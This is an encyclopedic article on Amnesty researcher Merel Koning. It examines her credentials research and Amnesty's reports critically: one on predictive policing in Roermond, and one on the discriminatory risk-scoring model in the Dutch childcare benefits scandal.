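# Merel Koning: privacy researcher and adviser on technology and human rights at Amnesty International Netherlands

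## Career: from privacy research to Amnesty International

Merel Koning is a Dutch researcher in data protection and human rights law who worked on technology and human rights for Amnesty International Netherlands. Koning became known for speaking on Amnesty's behalf about two of its reports. *We Sense Trouble* (2020) is about a police experiment in the city of Roermond that used roadside sensors and a mathematical model to pick out suspicious cars. *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) is about an algorithm in the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authorities wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and reclaimed their benefits.

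Both reports are about governments that use data on people to decide whom to suspect. Koning's earlier research was about how people can prove things about themselves while giving away as little data as possible, but some of the same concerns appear in it.

### Research in Nijmegen

In 2014 Koning was a PhD candidate in the Digital Security group at Radboud University Nijmegen and a member of the Privacy & Identity Lab, which also had members at the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology and Society. *The ABC of ABC* (Koning, Korenhof and colleagues, 2014) examined attribute-based credentials, a technology that cryptographers had mostly praised. Koning wrote it with Paulan Korenhof, a PhD candidate at the Tilburg institute, and two members of her own group: Gergely Alpár, also a PhD candidate, and Jaap-Henk Hoepman, an associate professor and the lab's scientific director. According to Hoepman's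 list on Radboud University's *Publications* page, the paper appeared in the proceedings of a conference on internet, law and politics, and the group presented a similar version at HotPETS 2014, a workshop in Amsterdam.

They said they wrote it because of a gap between disciplines. Cryptographers and computer engineers had published a good deal on credentials and reported that credentials protect privacy. Hardly anyone had discussed how credentials might affect a society that adopted them, because that question fell outside those researchers' usual field.

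An attribute here is any fact about a person, such as their age, name, social security number or favourite dish. A credential is a cryptographic container for a set of attributes. An issuer, such as a municipality, checks that the attributes are correct and signs them digitally, so that any later change can be detected. The holder keeps the credential on a smart card or similar device and can reveal one attribute without revealing the rest.

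The paper's running example is buying tobacco. The seller has to know that the customer is over 18. An ID card proves this, but it also shows the customer's name, date and place of birth and gender, which is more than the sale requires. Instead, the municipality issues a credential that contains the attribute "over 18". The customer puts the smart card with this credential into a tobacco vending machine, and the card proves that attribute without revealing anything else.

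What makes this possible is a zero-knowledge proof, a method of convincing someone that a statement is true without handing over the evidence for it. The card convinces the machine that it holds a credential with the municipality's signature and the right attribute inside, and never shows the credential itself. Two useful properties follow. Someone who compares the proofs from two purchases can't tell from them whether the same person made both. And the municipality plays no part in the check, so it doesn't find out where its residents buy cigarettes. Koning and colleagues contrast this with signing in to Spotify through a Facebook account, where a third party identifies the user and passes personal information along. (The protection has an obvious limit. If the attribute that the holder reveals is a name or a social security number, the purchases become linkable again.)

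The scheme relies on an institution, the scheme authority, to stop a shop from asking for too much information, because the mathematics can't prevent that. The authority signs a service provider's request only after the provider shows that the attributes it wants to read are relevant and proportionate. The authority also decides who may issue credentials, which attributes each issuer may vouch for, which service providers may join, and who gets a card. In a national identity system, a government agency might hold these powers. A looser commercial system might have no authority. Much of the privacy the scheme offers therefore depends on who runs it and how strictly.

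### Three warnings

The worries in the paper are mostly about credentials that work exactly as their designers intended.

One is that people turn into "haves" and "have nots". A credential shows only whether the holder has an attribute, and a service grants or refuses access accordingly. Much of what matters about a person doesn't fit a yes or a no. The paper gives the example of gender. Australia recognises a gender X, but if a credential scheme offers only "female" and "male", someone with gender X has to fit into one of the two, and the scheme's managers and issuers decide that. Koning and colleagues also suggest that people might come to understand themselves through the card's categories, much as some people decide whether they are ill by reading a thermometer. This is the most speculative part. They support it with philosophy of technology and sociology, not with observations of people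 using credentials, and they concede that a new technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used.

The argument about function creep, the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose, seems stronger because each step rests on an ordinary incentive. Businesses and public bodies want reliable information, which a credential supplies, and its reputation as "privacy-friendly" shields whoever asks for it from complaints. Asking for one more attribute takes almost no effort, so more services ask, including some that never used to ask for anything. Once most shops and offices accept the card, governments may make it compulsory. People then have to prove who or what they are more often than before, even though the technology was meant to spare them this.

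In the workshop version, Koning and colleagues also point out that people can now sign up for a supermarket discount card under a false name and still get the discount, which a credential would prevent. The loss would matter more to a whistleblower or journalist who needs to use a service without giving a full name, or to a parent who wants to let a child play a game above the official age limit.

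Koning and colleagues end their passage on function creep with a warning about discrimination. If everyone carries verified attributes and every service can easily ask for them, the risk of profiling grows, and providers may admit or refuse people based on a few attributes. They call this "attribute-based discrimination" and describe it as discrimination in a new jacket.

The paper shows a concern with data-driven discrimination six years before the Roermond report, specifically that a system can sort people unfairly even when every fact in it is true. This evidence is limited, since the point takes up only a few lines and the paper has four authors. They also argue that credentials can work against discrimination, because a person who can choose what to reveal can withhold a fact that others would hold against them. For instance, someone questioning their gender need not show a legal gender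 that differs from the one they live in.

The rest of the paper is a legal assessment of credentials against "data protection by design", the duty to build privacy safeguards into a system from the start, which was then part of a draft of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The four excluded data processing for criminal law enforcement, the area where Koning's best-known work at Amnesty would later begin.

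### Amnesty International

Few dates are available for Koning's career between Radboud and Amnesty. The speaker's biography for Maastricht University's lecture *Human Rights in the Data Driven World*, held during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes Koning as a senior policy officer at Amnesty in the Netherlands who previously worked as an academic researcher and consultant in data protection, human rights law and technology. It lists no clients or years.

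The earliest firm date for Koning's Amnesty post is September 2020. Amnesty International's *Netherlands* (2020), the announcement of *We Sense Trouble*, carries a statement from Koning as "Senior Policy Officer, Technology and Human Rights". By 26 July 2021, the Netherlands Helsinki Committee's *Suspect to begin with?* (2021), an account of a Dutch-language public event, was using "Senior advisor technology and human rights", but on 25 October the Taipei Times (2021) still used "senior policy officer". Amnesty may have promoted Koning in 2021 and the newspaper may have used an old title, or the two titles may be translations of one Dutch job title, so a promotion can't be dated from these sources.

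Koning's last dated job title on record is from 27 April 2022, when Koning spoke at an online event on Dutch welfare algorithms. NYU Law's announcement, *How Runaway Algorithms Brought Down the Dutch Government* (2022), lists "Dr. Merel Koning, Senior Advisor on technology and human rights, Amnesty International". Koning had presumably finished the doctorate by then, sometime after 2014.

In June 2026 Amnesty published a further report on the subject. Alexander Laufer, a researcher on technology and human rights, spoke for the Dutch section in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*. Amnesty's 2026 positions therefore shouldn't be attributed to Koning without further reason, though Laufer's role isn't evidence that Koning had left, since several people in an organisation can work on the same subject.

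### Risk profiling and its vocabulary

The credentials of 2014 could show a vending machine that a customer was over 18. The risk profiles that Koning criticised at Amnesty go further by using facts about a person to guess whether that person is likely to break a rule.

Risk profiling means sorting people by characteristics thought to predict fraud or crime, in order to decide whom to check. According to the glossary in Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), authorities who act on a profile choose their targets mainly by group statistics, rather than by anything the individual has done that concretely points to an offence. An inspector is profiling in this sense if they open a file because the applicant resembles people who committed fraud in the past, but not if they open it because two documents in it contradict each other. Critics object most to this reliance on group statistics.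 Supporters, according to Amnesty International, expect more consistent decisions and better use of scarce staff.

The resemblance is usually expressed as a risk score, a system's estimate of how likely it is that a person, vehicle or application involves fraud, error or crime. In predictive policing, police use data and models to estimate where a crime will happen or who will commit it, and the score determines where officers go. Amnesty International (2020) writes in the Dutch summary of *We Sense Trouble* that police use the scores to label some people or places "high risk", then intervene to prevent or detect the crime that the model predicted.

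A proxy is a characteristic that looks neutral but stands in for another. Postcode is the standard example, because in a segregated city it is closely linked to ethnicity. In the Dutch summary of its later report, Amnesty International (2026) argues that deleting the postcode from the data does little to help, since spending patterns, housing and even missed medical appointments can indirectly reveal the same information. Proxies also cause trouble in what the model is supposed to predict. Nobody has a complete list of who committed benefit fraud, so developers use what the files contain, such as applications with mistakes in them. A model built that way learns to find people who make mistakes, and an official may then treat them as fraudsters.

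Ethnic profiling is singling people out for checks because of their ethnicity, origin or nationality, without an objective justification. A familiar example is a police officer who stops a driver because of skin colour. A model can produce the same result without such an officer by scoring people on proxies, which are characteristics that look neutral but correlate with origin. *We Sense Trouble* covers this in a section headed "automated ethnic profiling".

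A false positive is a person or case that a system flags wrongly. The technology news site TNW (2020) reported that Amnesty had found many in Roermond. They are hard to avoid when the offence is rare. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 100,000 cars pass a sensor and 100 of them carry thieves. A very good system might flag 90 of those 100 and only 1 percent of the other 99,900, but that 1 percent is 999 cars. The police would then stop about eleven cars without thieves for every one with them. If the model also relies on a proxy for origin, the drivers stopped wrongly will not be a random selection of the people on the road.

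## Predictive policing in Roermond: the 2020 report

Roermond is a small Dutch city on the German border. Its biggest attraction is a designer outlet centre that draws about 8 million visitors a year, as well as pickpockets and shoplifters. In January 2019 the Dutch police began giving risk scores to cars that drove there, hoping to find thieves before they reached the shops. They named this the Sensing project and called the city a "living lab". Amnesty published *We Sense Trouble* on 29 September 2020 and demanded that the police stop the project.

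In Amnesty International's press release, Koning called algorithmic policing systems "prejudicial not predictive" and said the police had designed this one "to racially profile and target people of Eastern European nationality". Koning may have helped to write the report, but its credits list no individual authors, and Vice (2020) named only one, Gerbrig Klos.

### One car through the system

The police took the description of a typical travelling gang from an internal study of theft in Roermond and turned it into simple rules that a computer could check against camera data and police files. They kept the weight of each rule secret, so nobody outside the police can reproduce a score. Amnesty International pieced together a probable list of the rules from interviews, news articles and published documents.

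Suppose a small white rental car, four years old and with a German number plate, crosses the border with four people in it and heads for the outlet centre. It passes cameras on the main access roads and around the centre, the locations given in *Reactie Amnesty International op kabinetsreactie rapport ‘We Sense Trouble’* by Dagmar Oudshoorn (2021), who was the director of Amnesty's Dutch section. The cameras record the number plate and the car's make, model and colour, and successive sightings show its route. The system also checks the plate against police files for stolen cars, false plates and links to earlier crime.

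This car would match several rules. The police were interested in small white German rental cars between three and five years old, and in cars coming from Germany towards the shops. They also treated several people in one car as a sign of a gang, although they doubted this rule was useful, since most visitors come with other people. Amnesty reported that the police were experimenting with millimetre-wave sensors, a kind of radar, to count passengers. The minister of justice later said that number-plate cameras were the only sensors in use.

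Each match adds points. In Roermond, a total above a set threshold is enough for a "hit", although Dutch police normally use that word when they have confirmed a suspicion, for instance by finding stolen goods.

The control room and the phones of officers on duty then receive an alert, according to a written exchange in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2020) between the members of parliament Van Beukering-Huijbregts and Verhoeven and the minister of justice and security, Ferdinand Grapperhaus. Officers can ignore the alert. If they find the car, they decide whether to stop it. The minister says they base this decision on what they observe, including behaviour and circumstances, while Amnesty says they look at whether the passengers fit their idea of a "mobile bandit". The police didn't keep detailed enough records of the stops to show which account is closer to the truth.

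At a stop, officers usually ask everyone in the car for identification. Amnesty found that they relied on the Road Traffic Act, which lets police stop any car to check compliance with traffic rules but gives them no power to search it. Officers commonly ask drivers to open the boot anyway, and most drivers don't know that they may refuse. The minister, however, said the checks were based on administrative law. The project's steering group, on which the mayor, the public prosecutor and the police sat, then told Amnesty that officers used both laws.

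The police kept the hit in a project database for a year. If officers followed it up, an entry also went into the ordinary police records, where it could stay for up to five years. The police also kept the movements of every car, with or without a hit, in a separate database for a month to study travel patterns and improve the model.

### Mass surveillance

Amnesty's researchers worked on the case from September 2019 to August 2020, relying largely on documents that the police had released after a freedom of information request. They interviewed two senior officers responsible for the project and gave the police a chance to correct the factual findings. They didn't investigate individual stops, because the records were too poor to identify the people affected. The report is therefore good evidence of how the police designed the project, but much weaker evidence of what happened during the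 stops.

Amnesty defines indiscriminate mass surveillance as bulk collection or use of communication or location data that isn't aimed at a particular person, group or place and isn't based on reasonable suspicion. The Sensing project recorded everyone who drove past, and driving to a shopping centre isn't grounds for suspecting someone of a crime. Amnesty holds that such surveillance is never proportionate. It also said the police had no adequate legal basis, because they relied on an article of the Police Act that describes their general task, which Dutch courts accept only for minor intrusions on privacy.

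The cabinet answered on 11 December 2020 in a letter from Grapperhaus to the lower house of parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The minister denied that the surveillance was indiscriminate, saying the project targeted the working methods of one group of offenders. The cameras stood only on selected roads, and he argued that they worked like the number-plate cameras on motorways and that existing case law gave the police enough authority.

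In a letter replying to parliament on 22 January 2021, Oudshoorn conceded that there wasn't a camera on every street, but pointed out that ordinary number-plate cameras compare plates with a list of wanted vehicles, whereas the Roermond system scored drivers nobody was looking for. Oudshoorn also noted that the minister had cited no judgment to support the claim about case law.

Much of this dispute is about the word "targeted". The minister used it to describe the purpose of the search, while Amnesty used it to describe whose data the police collected. Amnesty is right that the collection wasn't targeted in its sense, since both sides agree that the police stored data on all passing cars for a month. Its claim that mass surveillance can *never* be proportionate is more contestable, but the case against the project doesn't depend on it, because the offences were minor and the police hadn't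 shown which less intrusive measures they had tried.

### "Mobile banditry" and the number plate

The project covered "mobile banditry", a police term for property crime by travelling groups, rather than all theft in Roermond. Amnesty found that the internal study excluded people with Dutch nationality, a Dutch birthplace or a registered address in the Netherlands. The police figures in the report's annex show how many suspects this excluded.

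| Suspects in Roermond, 2010–2014 | Shoplifting | Pickpocketing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All suspects | 1,740 | 114 | 1,854 |
| Dutch nationals | 1,042 | 64 | 1,106 |
| Met the criteria for "mobile banditry" | 293 | 20 | 313 |

About 60 percent of the suspects were Dutch, and only 17 percent counted as mobile bandits. Nationality helped to decide who belonged to that minority. Police may reasonably devote a project to a minority of thieves, especially organised ones, but this definition would have excluded a gang of Dutch citizens who drove from Rotterdam to steal handbags, however organised they were. Amnesty called this direct discrimination by nationality and, because Roma are more likely to hold an Eastern European passport than a Dutch one, indirect discrimination by ethnic origin.

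Koning made the same point to the Taipei Times in 2021, saying that the system mainly targeted people from eastern European countries and specifically Roma. The internal study supports her claim about Roma. It associated mobile banditry with Roma, although Dutch police don't record suspects' ethnicity. It relied on Bulgarian and Romanian police officers, who had estimated from experience that Roma groups committed 90 percent of pickpocketing. Amnesty objected that the estimate gave no information about Roermond and came from countries where police had a record of discriminating against Roma.

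Amnesty overstated one thing when it defined mobile banditry in its press release as theft "committed specifically by people from Eastern European countries". The annex lists Belgians and Germans among the shoplifting suspects who met the criteria.

The minister used the Council of the European Union's 2010 definition, which covers groups of offenders who systematically enrich themselves through property crime or fraud and operate internationally. It mentions no nationality. The minister wrote that police also pursued other thieves in Roermond, but without the sensors. According to the minister, mobile gangs committed a third of the offences there. Oudshoorn objected that the published figure was 17 percent. The two figures could both be right, because the 17 percent is a share of suspects, and a professional gang may steal more per person. But the minister refused to publish the analysis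 behind the cabinet's figure, so outsiders can't check it.

The number plate was the most direct link between nationality and the score. In September 2018 the police said publicly that a Romanian plate would add points. A year later they said that the thieves mostly drove cars with German plates, and in August 2020 they told Amnesty that the rule on the plate's country wasn't in use because it was too generic. In October the minister told parliament that algorithms may not use nationality as a risk factor and that number plates shouldn't be used to get around this ban. But in December the minister confirmed that the profile included cars from three countries, and Oudshoorn quotes the cabinet naming them as Great Britain, Romania and Bulgaria.

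The cabinet defended the rule by saying that the prosecutor had approved it as proportionate and that a plate could never produce a hit by itself. A police spokeswoman, Mireille Beentjes, repeated the second argument to the Taipei Times: "More features were needed for that." This is true of any scoring system and doesn't answer the objection. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a hit takes 10 points. Two otherwise identical cars on the same route each have 8, but one has a Romanian plate, which adds 3. Only that car becomes a hit. The plate would not have been enough alone, but it is the only reason the police stop that car and not the other.

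In 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court had already ruled on a similar practice in Moelander, an operation in which police selected cars with Central or Eastern European plates. It held that this indirectly distinguished people by nationality or ethnic origin, which the police could justify only in specific circumstances. An appeal court found no such justification in June 2020. The minister read the Supreme Court's ruling as allowing police to use a plate as one factor among several. Oudshoorn replied that the case concerned one officer's decision to stop a car, and that the judges had not addressed automated profiles.

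### Results and false positives

Amnesty argued from the project's design, without a count, that rules this general must produce many false positives. The minister told parliament that the project led to 20 checks in the last quarter of 2019, and that in 10 of them the system had selected the car correctly according to the profile. This figure, which Oudshoorn repeated, is the closest available to a count. According to Amnesty, the project counted a hit as positive when the people in the car fitted the target profile, so a correct selection did not necessarily mean that they were caught with stolen goods. It is unclear how many of the 20 checks had any criminal consequence.

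The police admitted to Amnesty that they couldn't properly measure whether the project prevented theft. Many hits got no follow-up, often because no officer was free. When the police did evaluate a stop, or a case where a patrol car had only driven by, they counted it as a success if the targeted car then left Roermond. But some of those drivers may have been passing through anyway.

Amnesty knew about this difficulty before it began the investigation. In May 2019 its Dutch section held a two-day meeting of police representatives, academics and civil liberties groups, recorded in *PHRP Expert Meeting on Predictive Policing*. The participants thought it almost impossible to establish whether predicting where crime will happen reduces it. Thieves may move elsewhere. Crime fell in some areas that used PRECOBS, a German system, but also in areas that didn't. And if a patrol scares off a burglar,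 nobody learns whether the prediction was right. Police could find out by not acting on some predictions and seeing whether the crimes occur, but they can seldom do that in practice.

The participants were less absolute about errors than *We Sense Trouble* is about surveillance. They thought a false positive might be acceptable if it didn't affect the person's rights, but that a court deciding on imprisonment should avoid one at all costs. A roadside check falls somewhere between these, and its effects can outlast the stop. If officers mistakenly link a car to mobile banditry in police records, that entry can raise the car's score on its next visit and contribute to another mistake.

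Grapperhaus replied that the police kept a "whitelist" of cars they had stopped wrongly, so that they wouldn't repeatedly check the same driver. But the steering group told Amnesty that officers decided for themselves what to record, even after a stop that turned up no offence, and that the police had no criteria for calling a stop wrongful. The whitelist also meant keeping more data on people who had done nothing wrong.

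### Safeguards that the two sides disputed

EU law requires police to assess the risks to people's rights before processing data in ways likely to put those rights at high risk. Amnesty reported that the police had made no such assessment for Roermond and hadn't consulted the Dutch Data Protection Authority. The minister said that an assessment existed and had found no high-risk data, and therefore no need to consult the regulator. Amnesty asked for a copy on 14 December 2020 and had not received one when Oudshoorn wrote to parliament. Even if the assessment exists, its conclusion is hard to accept, because European guidelines list scoring people, monitoring public places and processing location data on a large scale as signs of high risk, and the project did all three.

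The minister also said that the police had been open about the project from the start. But according to minutes quoted by Oudshoorn, the steering group agreed in October 2017 not to inform the city council until there were results to report, and decided in April 2018 to keep communication "low-profile". The council discussed the project several times from June 2018, but never received detailed plans or interim reports.

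Grapperhaus rejected Amnesty's three main recommendations to lawmakers. The minister wrote that a ban on algorithms without proper safeguards was unnecessary because government guidelines already contained the safeguards. He also saw no need for a compulsory human rights test, because the government already checks every bill against human rights, or for a new supervisor, because researchers had found no legal gap that called for one. Oudshoorn replied that the guidelines weren't binding and that the police had introduced the Sensing project without a bill, so the human rights check had never applied to it. The researchers Grapperhaus cited had also found that the existing supervisors weren't systematically investigating government algorithms.

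### The end of the project

The minister refused to halt the project or destroy its data, but told Van Beukering-Huijbregts and colleagues that it was already at a standstill because incidents had fallen sharply in 2020 and the police had other priorities. The Taipei Times later reported that the project ended in October 2020 and that the police said they lacked the capacity to follow up the data. October was the month after Amnesty's report, but neither the minister's explanation nor the police's credits Amnesty with the decision.

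The police and the minister also maintained that the project had never been predictive policing. Grapperhaus called it "risk assessment" using profiles, and Beentjes said that a person always checked the data. The minister's own example of a system that might count as predictive policing was the Crime Anticipation System, which divides the Netherlands into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimates where and when crime is most likely. An analyst reviews that system's predictions too, so human review doesn't distinguish it from the Roermond project. In Roermond the police had built a profile from past suspects and used it to guess what the people in a car were about to do. That fits even the minister's definition of predictive policing as predicting behaviour by monitoring and by analysing historical information.

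The Crime Anticipation System had been available to every local police team since July 2018, and it was still in place when the Roermond project stopped. Amnesty International noted that the police had rolled it out nationally even though an evaluation of the pilot found no evidence that it worked. The system scores places instead of people, but the problem of proxies remains. According to the Amnesty International meeting record, its developers deleted the category "non-Western immigrants" in 2017 but kept average income and welfare benefits in the data.

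## The childcare benefits algorithm: the 2021 report

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities began scoring applications for childcare benefit to decide which ones an official should check, much as the Roermond police later scored cars to decide which ones to stop. Amnesty published its report on the benefits system on 26 October 2021.

The Netherlands introduced childcare benefit in 2005 and paid it in advance, before checking applications, which left it open to abuse. From 2011 the government became much stricter about fraud. The tax authorities wrongly accused families, some of whom lost their homes or went bankrupt. The scandal became public in 2018, a parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021. The exact number of families affected is unknown, but 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021, according to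 Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

### One application through the model

The tax authorities called their system the risk classification model. The most detailed account of it is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020 by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The authority's investigators questioned staff, inspected the computer systems and obtained eight versions of the model's scoring rules.

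Suppose a Polish woman in Rotterdam applies for childcare benefit for two children. She is single and works full time for the minimum wage. As an EU citizen registered with a Dutch municipality, she has the same right to the benefit as her Dutch neighbour.

A computer first calculates a draft award. Each month, before the tax authorities turn all the waiting drafts into formal decisions, the model checks each application against a scorecard. The scorecard gives points for a few dozen indicators, such as family composition, income and the distance between the home and the day-care centre. The points add up to a risk score between 0 and 1, which here means the likelihood of an error, not of fraud.

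The model assigned points based on its training on past applications, some correct and some incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher it scored. Staff periodically added new examples and retrained the model, which made it a self-learning algorithm.

One of the indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model didn't distinguish between other nationalities, such as Polish and Ghanaian, and it counted a Dutch citizen with a second nationality as Dutch. On the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator either added 8 points or subtracted 1. The scorecard identifies the two answers only by a code, but the director of the benefits department told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk, so non-Dutch applicants presumably got the 8 points.

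The applicant's nationality can't produce a high score by itself, but combined with other indicators it may put her among the 100 highest scores, which go to an official for a manual check. (The department also told investigators that officials in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, which doesn't quite fit with a fixed number of 100.) The official can look up her nationality but can't see which indicators made the model select her. Her payment may be delayed, and she will probably get a letter asking for evidence. If the official is satisfied, she gets her money, including any arrears.

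According to Amnesty International, a missing signature on the day-care contract was enough for the tax authorities to reclaim everything they had paid a parent and stop all future benefits. An official could also label the parent a fraudster, however small the error. If the parent had to repay more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the tax authorities automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. A single parent with two children and a full-time job at the minimum wage could receive over €3,000 a month, and so would pass the €10,000 threshold within four months. Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer.

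### Nationality and ethnicity

Amnesty accepts that a state may consider nationality when deciding who is entitled to a benefit. It objects that the tax authorities used nationality to guess who had made a mistake or was cheating. The Polish woman and her Dutch neighbour had equal rights, but she was more likely to face a check, and the tax authorities had no objective reason for the difference. Amnesty calls this discrimination whether or not the official who opened her file was prejudiced, because the model had already selected her.

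The regulator also found discrimination by nationality. It pointed out that the indicator didn't establish whether someone qualified for the benefit. The tax authorities could instead have asked whether an applicant was Dutch, an EU citizen registered with a municipality, or a citizen of another country with a valid residence permit, a test the Polish woman would have passed.

In August 2021, responding to Amnesty's draft findings, the government argued that considering whether someone was a Dutch citizen didn't amount to using nationality as a risk factor. This is unconvincing, because a yes-or-no question about Dutch citizenship sorts people by nationality, even if it puts all foreigners in one group. The government also said that the regulator hadn't found officials ending benefits because of nationality, but Amnesty's complaint was about who got checked, not whose benefits were ended.

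Amnesty went further than the regulator by finding ethnic profiling, which its English text calls "racial profiling". It relied on the EU Court of Justice, which lists common nationality among the features of an ethnic group, and on a UN committee whose definition of racial profiling covers reliance "to any degree" on national or ethnic origin. Amnesty also inferred from the indicator that whoever designed or used the model thought people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. The regulator had not found enough evidence of racial discrimination. It couldn't establish that the tax authorities had meant to distinguish people by ethnic origin, or could have foreseen that they would.

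The regulator's narrower conclusion about the model seems safer than Amnesty's. The indicator put Germans and Ghanaians in the same category, while a Dutch citizen of Turkish descent counted as Dutch. Amnesty's inference about beliefs is also weak, because staff chose to include nationality but the training determined how much it counted. Foreign applicants may have made more mistakes on Dutch forms. The tax authorities' account supports this possibility. They said the indicator later stopped being useful because better public information and a better application form had reduced the number of errors. None of this justifies using the indicator, but it makes prejudice a less certain explanation.

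The evidence of ethnic bias is stronger in the manual fraud investigations. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials retrieved data on all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. According to their own summary of the case, they found no link between nationality and abuse. Officials also referred to families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". But people from the Dutch Caribbean are Dutch citizens, so the model's nationality indicator would have worked in their favour.

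### Feedback, secrecy and money

Amnesty warns that a self-learning system can reinforce its own bias. In an invented example, 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 10 percent of each group make a mistake. Officials check 100 of the Dutch applications and find 10 mistakes, then check 300 of the foreign applications and find 30. If the developers treat every unchecked application as correct, foreigners appear to make three times as many mistakes. The next scorecard gives them more points, officials check even more of them, and the gap grows. If the developers compare only the checked applications, they find the same 10 percent error rate in both groups.

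Which of these is closer to what happened depends on how the tax authorities chose their training examples. Amnesty worked from public documents and had no access to the model, which the government hadn't yet published, so its chapter on self-learning algorithms describes amplified bias as a risk. The press release, Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms*, is less careful and states that the result was a "discriminatory loop". The indicator's later history doesn't fit a loop that only gets worse, because retraining in 2018 showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors, and it was gone from the scorecard by October. Proxies such as income could still have preserved some of the effect.

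Amnesty also calls the model a "black box", meaning that people can't see how it arrives at a result. But a list of a few dozen indicators with points isn't especially difficult to understand, and the regulator's investigators could read it. The official couldn't explain a score because the tax authorities didn't show officials the reasons, though they could have. Nobody even told parents that an algorithm had selected them, and a lawyer couldn't have found out from their files.

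EU data protection law didn't solve this. According to Amnesty, the right to meaningful information about an algorithm's logic covers only decisions a computer makes entirely by itself. A parent whose application the system approved automatically therefore had a right to an explanation, but the Polish woman did not, because an official had looked at her file. This is probably the best argument in the report, because the law excluded the people who most needed an explanation.

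Finally, Amnesty argues that the tax authorities had a financial incentive to reclaim as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true. They had to show that their new methods of detecting fraud recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the costs. This incentive also conflicted with the model's purpose, which the department's director said was to catch mistakes early and spare parents large repayments later, because a mistake corrected before payment leaves nothing to reclaim. However, the same incentive would have existed if officials had picked the files by hand.

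### Koning as spokesperson

Koning spoke for Amnesty when the report came out. In the press release, Koning said that "the black box system resulted in a black hole of accountability" because the tax authorities had trusted an algorithm without proper oversight. Koning also said that the process had ruined thousands of lives and had included "a xenophobic algorithm based on racial profiling". DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) carried the second statement the same day.

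It is less clear who wrote the report. Its opening pages credit the cover illustrator, Tosca van der Weerden, but no individual author. Koning and an Amnesty colleague, Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva, did sign an article about it for the digital rights network EDRi. *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* sets out Amnesty's demands.

Amnesty presented the report on 26 October 2021 at a side event during the UN General Assembly in New York. The press release announced the event, DutchNews.nl mentioned it that day, and Amnesty later confirmed it in a Q&A. None of these sources names the speaker, so it is unclear whether Koning presented the report.

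### How much harm the algorithm did

Amnesty International's questions and answers about the report, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines*, describe the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Amnesty writes there that it doesn't know how many people the model harmed and that it interviewed no victims. It lists risk profiling as one of several government errors. The press release gives the less well-supported impression that the model played a larger role, saying that the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents "as a result" of the algorithm's design.

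If the model sent officials 100 applications a month, it sent roughly 8,400 from 2013 to the end of 2019. Many of these must have led to nothing worse than a delay, and 42,000 parents had come forward by mid-2021. The estimate could be well off, since officials may have checked every score above 0.8, but it suggests that many victims got into trouble some other way.

Another way was through the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a tax authority team set up in 2013 to find organised fraud. Its investigations usually began with a suspicion about a childcare business. A health inspector might report too many children at one childminder, or someone might log in to several parents' accounts from the same internet address. The team then collected data on the applicants connected with the case, including their nationality. The regulator reported that CAF sometimes looked up risk scores for extra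 information, but didn't use the model to choose its cases. The regulator found discrimination in CAF's work too, and called the searches for all Ghanaian and all Bulgarian applicants "extremely improper".

The rules on repayment then turned small errors into large debts. The state reimbursed up to 96 percent of childcare costs for parents on low incomes. A parent with costs of €20,000 could receive €19,200 and had to contribute the remaining €800. If the parent paid €100 too little, the tax authorities could reclaim the full €19,200. Poorer parents owed more because they had received larger benefits, and they had less money to repay the debt.

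The official inquiries mostly blamed this harshness. The National Ombudsman concluded in 2017 that the benefits department had been disproportionately hard on parents. A government advisory committee later found that the department had deliberately sought out and crossed the limits of enforcement. According to Amnesty's summary, the parliamentary committee described increasingly severe and automated enforcement that left hardly any room for individual circumstances.

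The algorithm helped to decide who got checked, but the rules caused most of the harm that followed. If officials had chosen files at random, a parent with a missing signature could still have lost everything, although fewer of those parents would have been foreigners. With milder rules, the model would still have discriminated, but mainly through delays and requests for documents. Amnesty's case for regulating such systems still holds, but the scandal is weaker evidence of the harm an algorithm can do by itself than the press release implies.

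### The government's reply and compensation

The government replied on the day of publication. In DG Toeslagen's *Reactie op uw rapport* (2021), the state secretary for finance, Alexandra van Huffelen, and the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, apologised again to the parents. They wrote that the department's approach to fraud had been neither fair nor unbiased, and that parents without Dutch nationality had been more likely to face a check for that reason alone. This is hard to reconcile with the government's argument two months earlier that nationality hadn't been a risk factor. The ministers didn't accept the finding of ethnic profiling, but offered to discuss where Amnesty and the regulator differed. They also said the model had not been used since 2020.

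The report soon led to the model's publication. On 27 October a member of parliament, Renske Leijten, asked the government to publish it, and van Huffelen did so on 26 November. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) lists documents including a 75-page data protection assessment and a working manual from March 2014. The finance ministry then analysed whom the model had selected. In April 2022 it told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The figures supported Amnesty's earlier argument, based on the model's design, that this would happen.

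The regulator had meanwhile fined the finance minister €2.75 million, the technology magazine Computable reported. The fine covered the model, and also data on Dutch citizens' second nationality that the tax authorities had kept but should have deleted in January 2014. In May 2018 their system still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality. They had told the regulator in July 2017 that they held no such data on Dutch applicants and didn't select people for checks by nationality. The department's director admitted in April 2019 that this was inaccurate.

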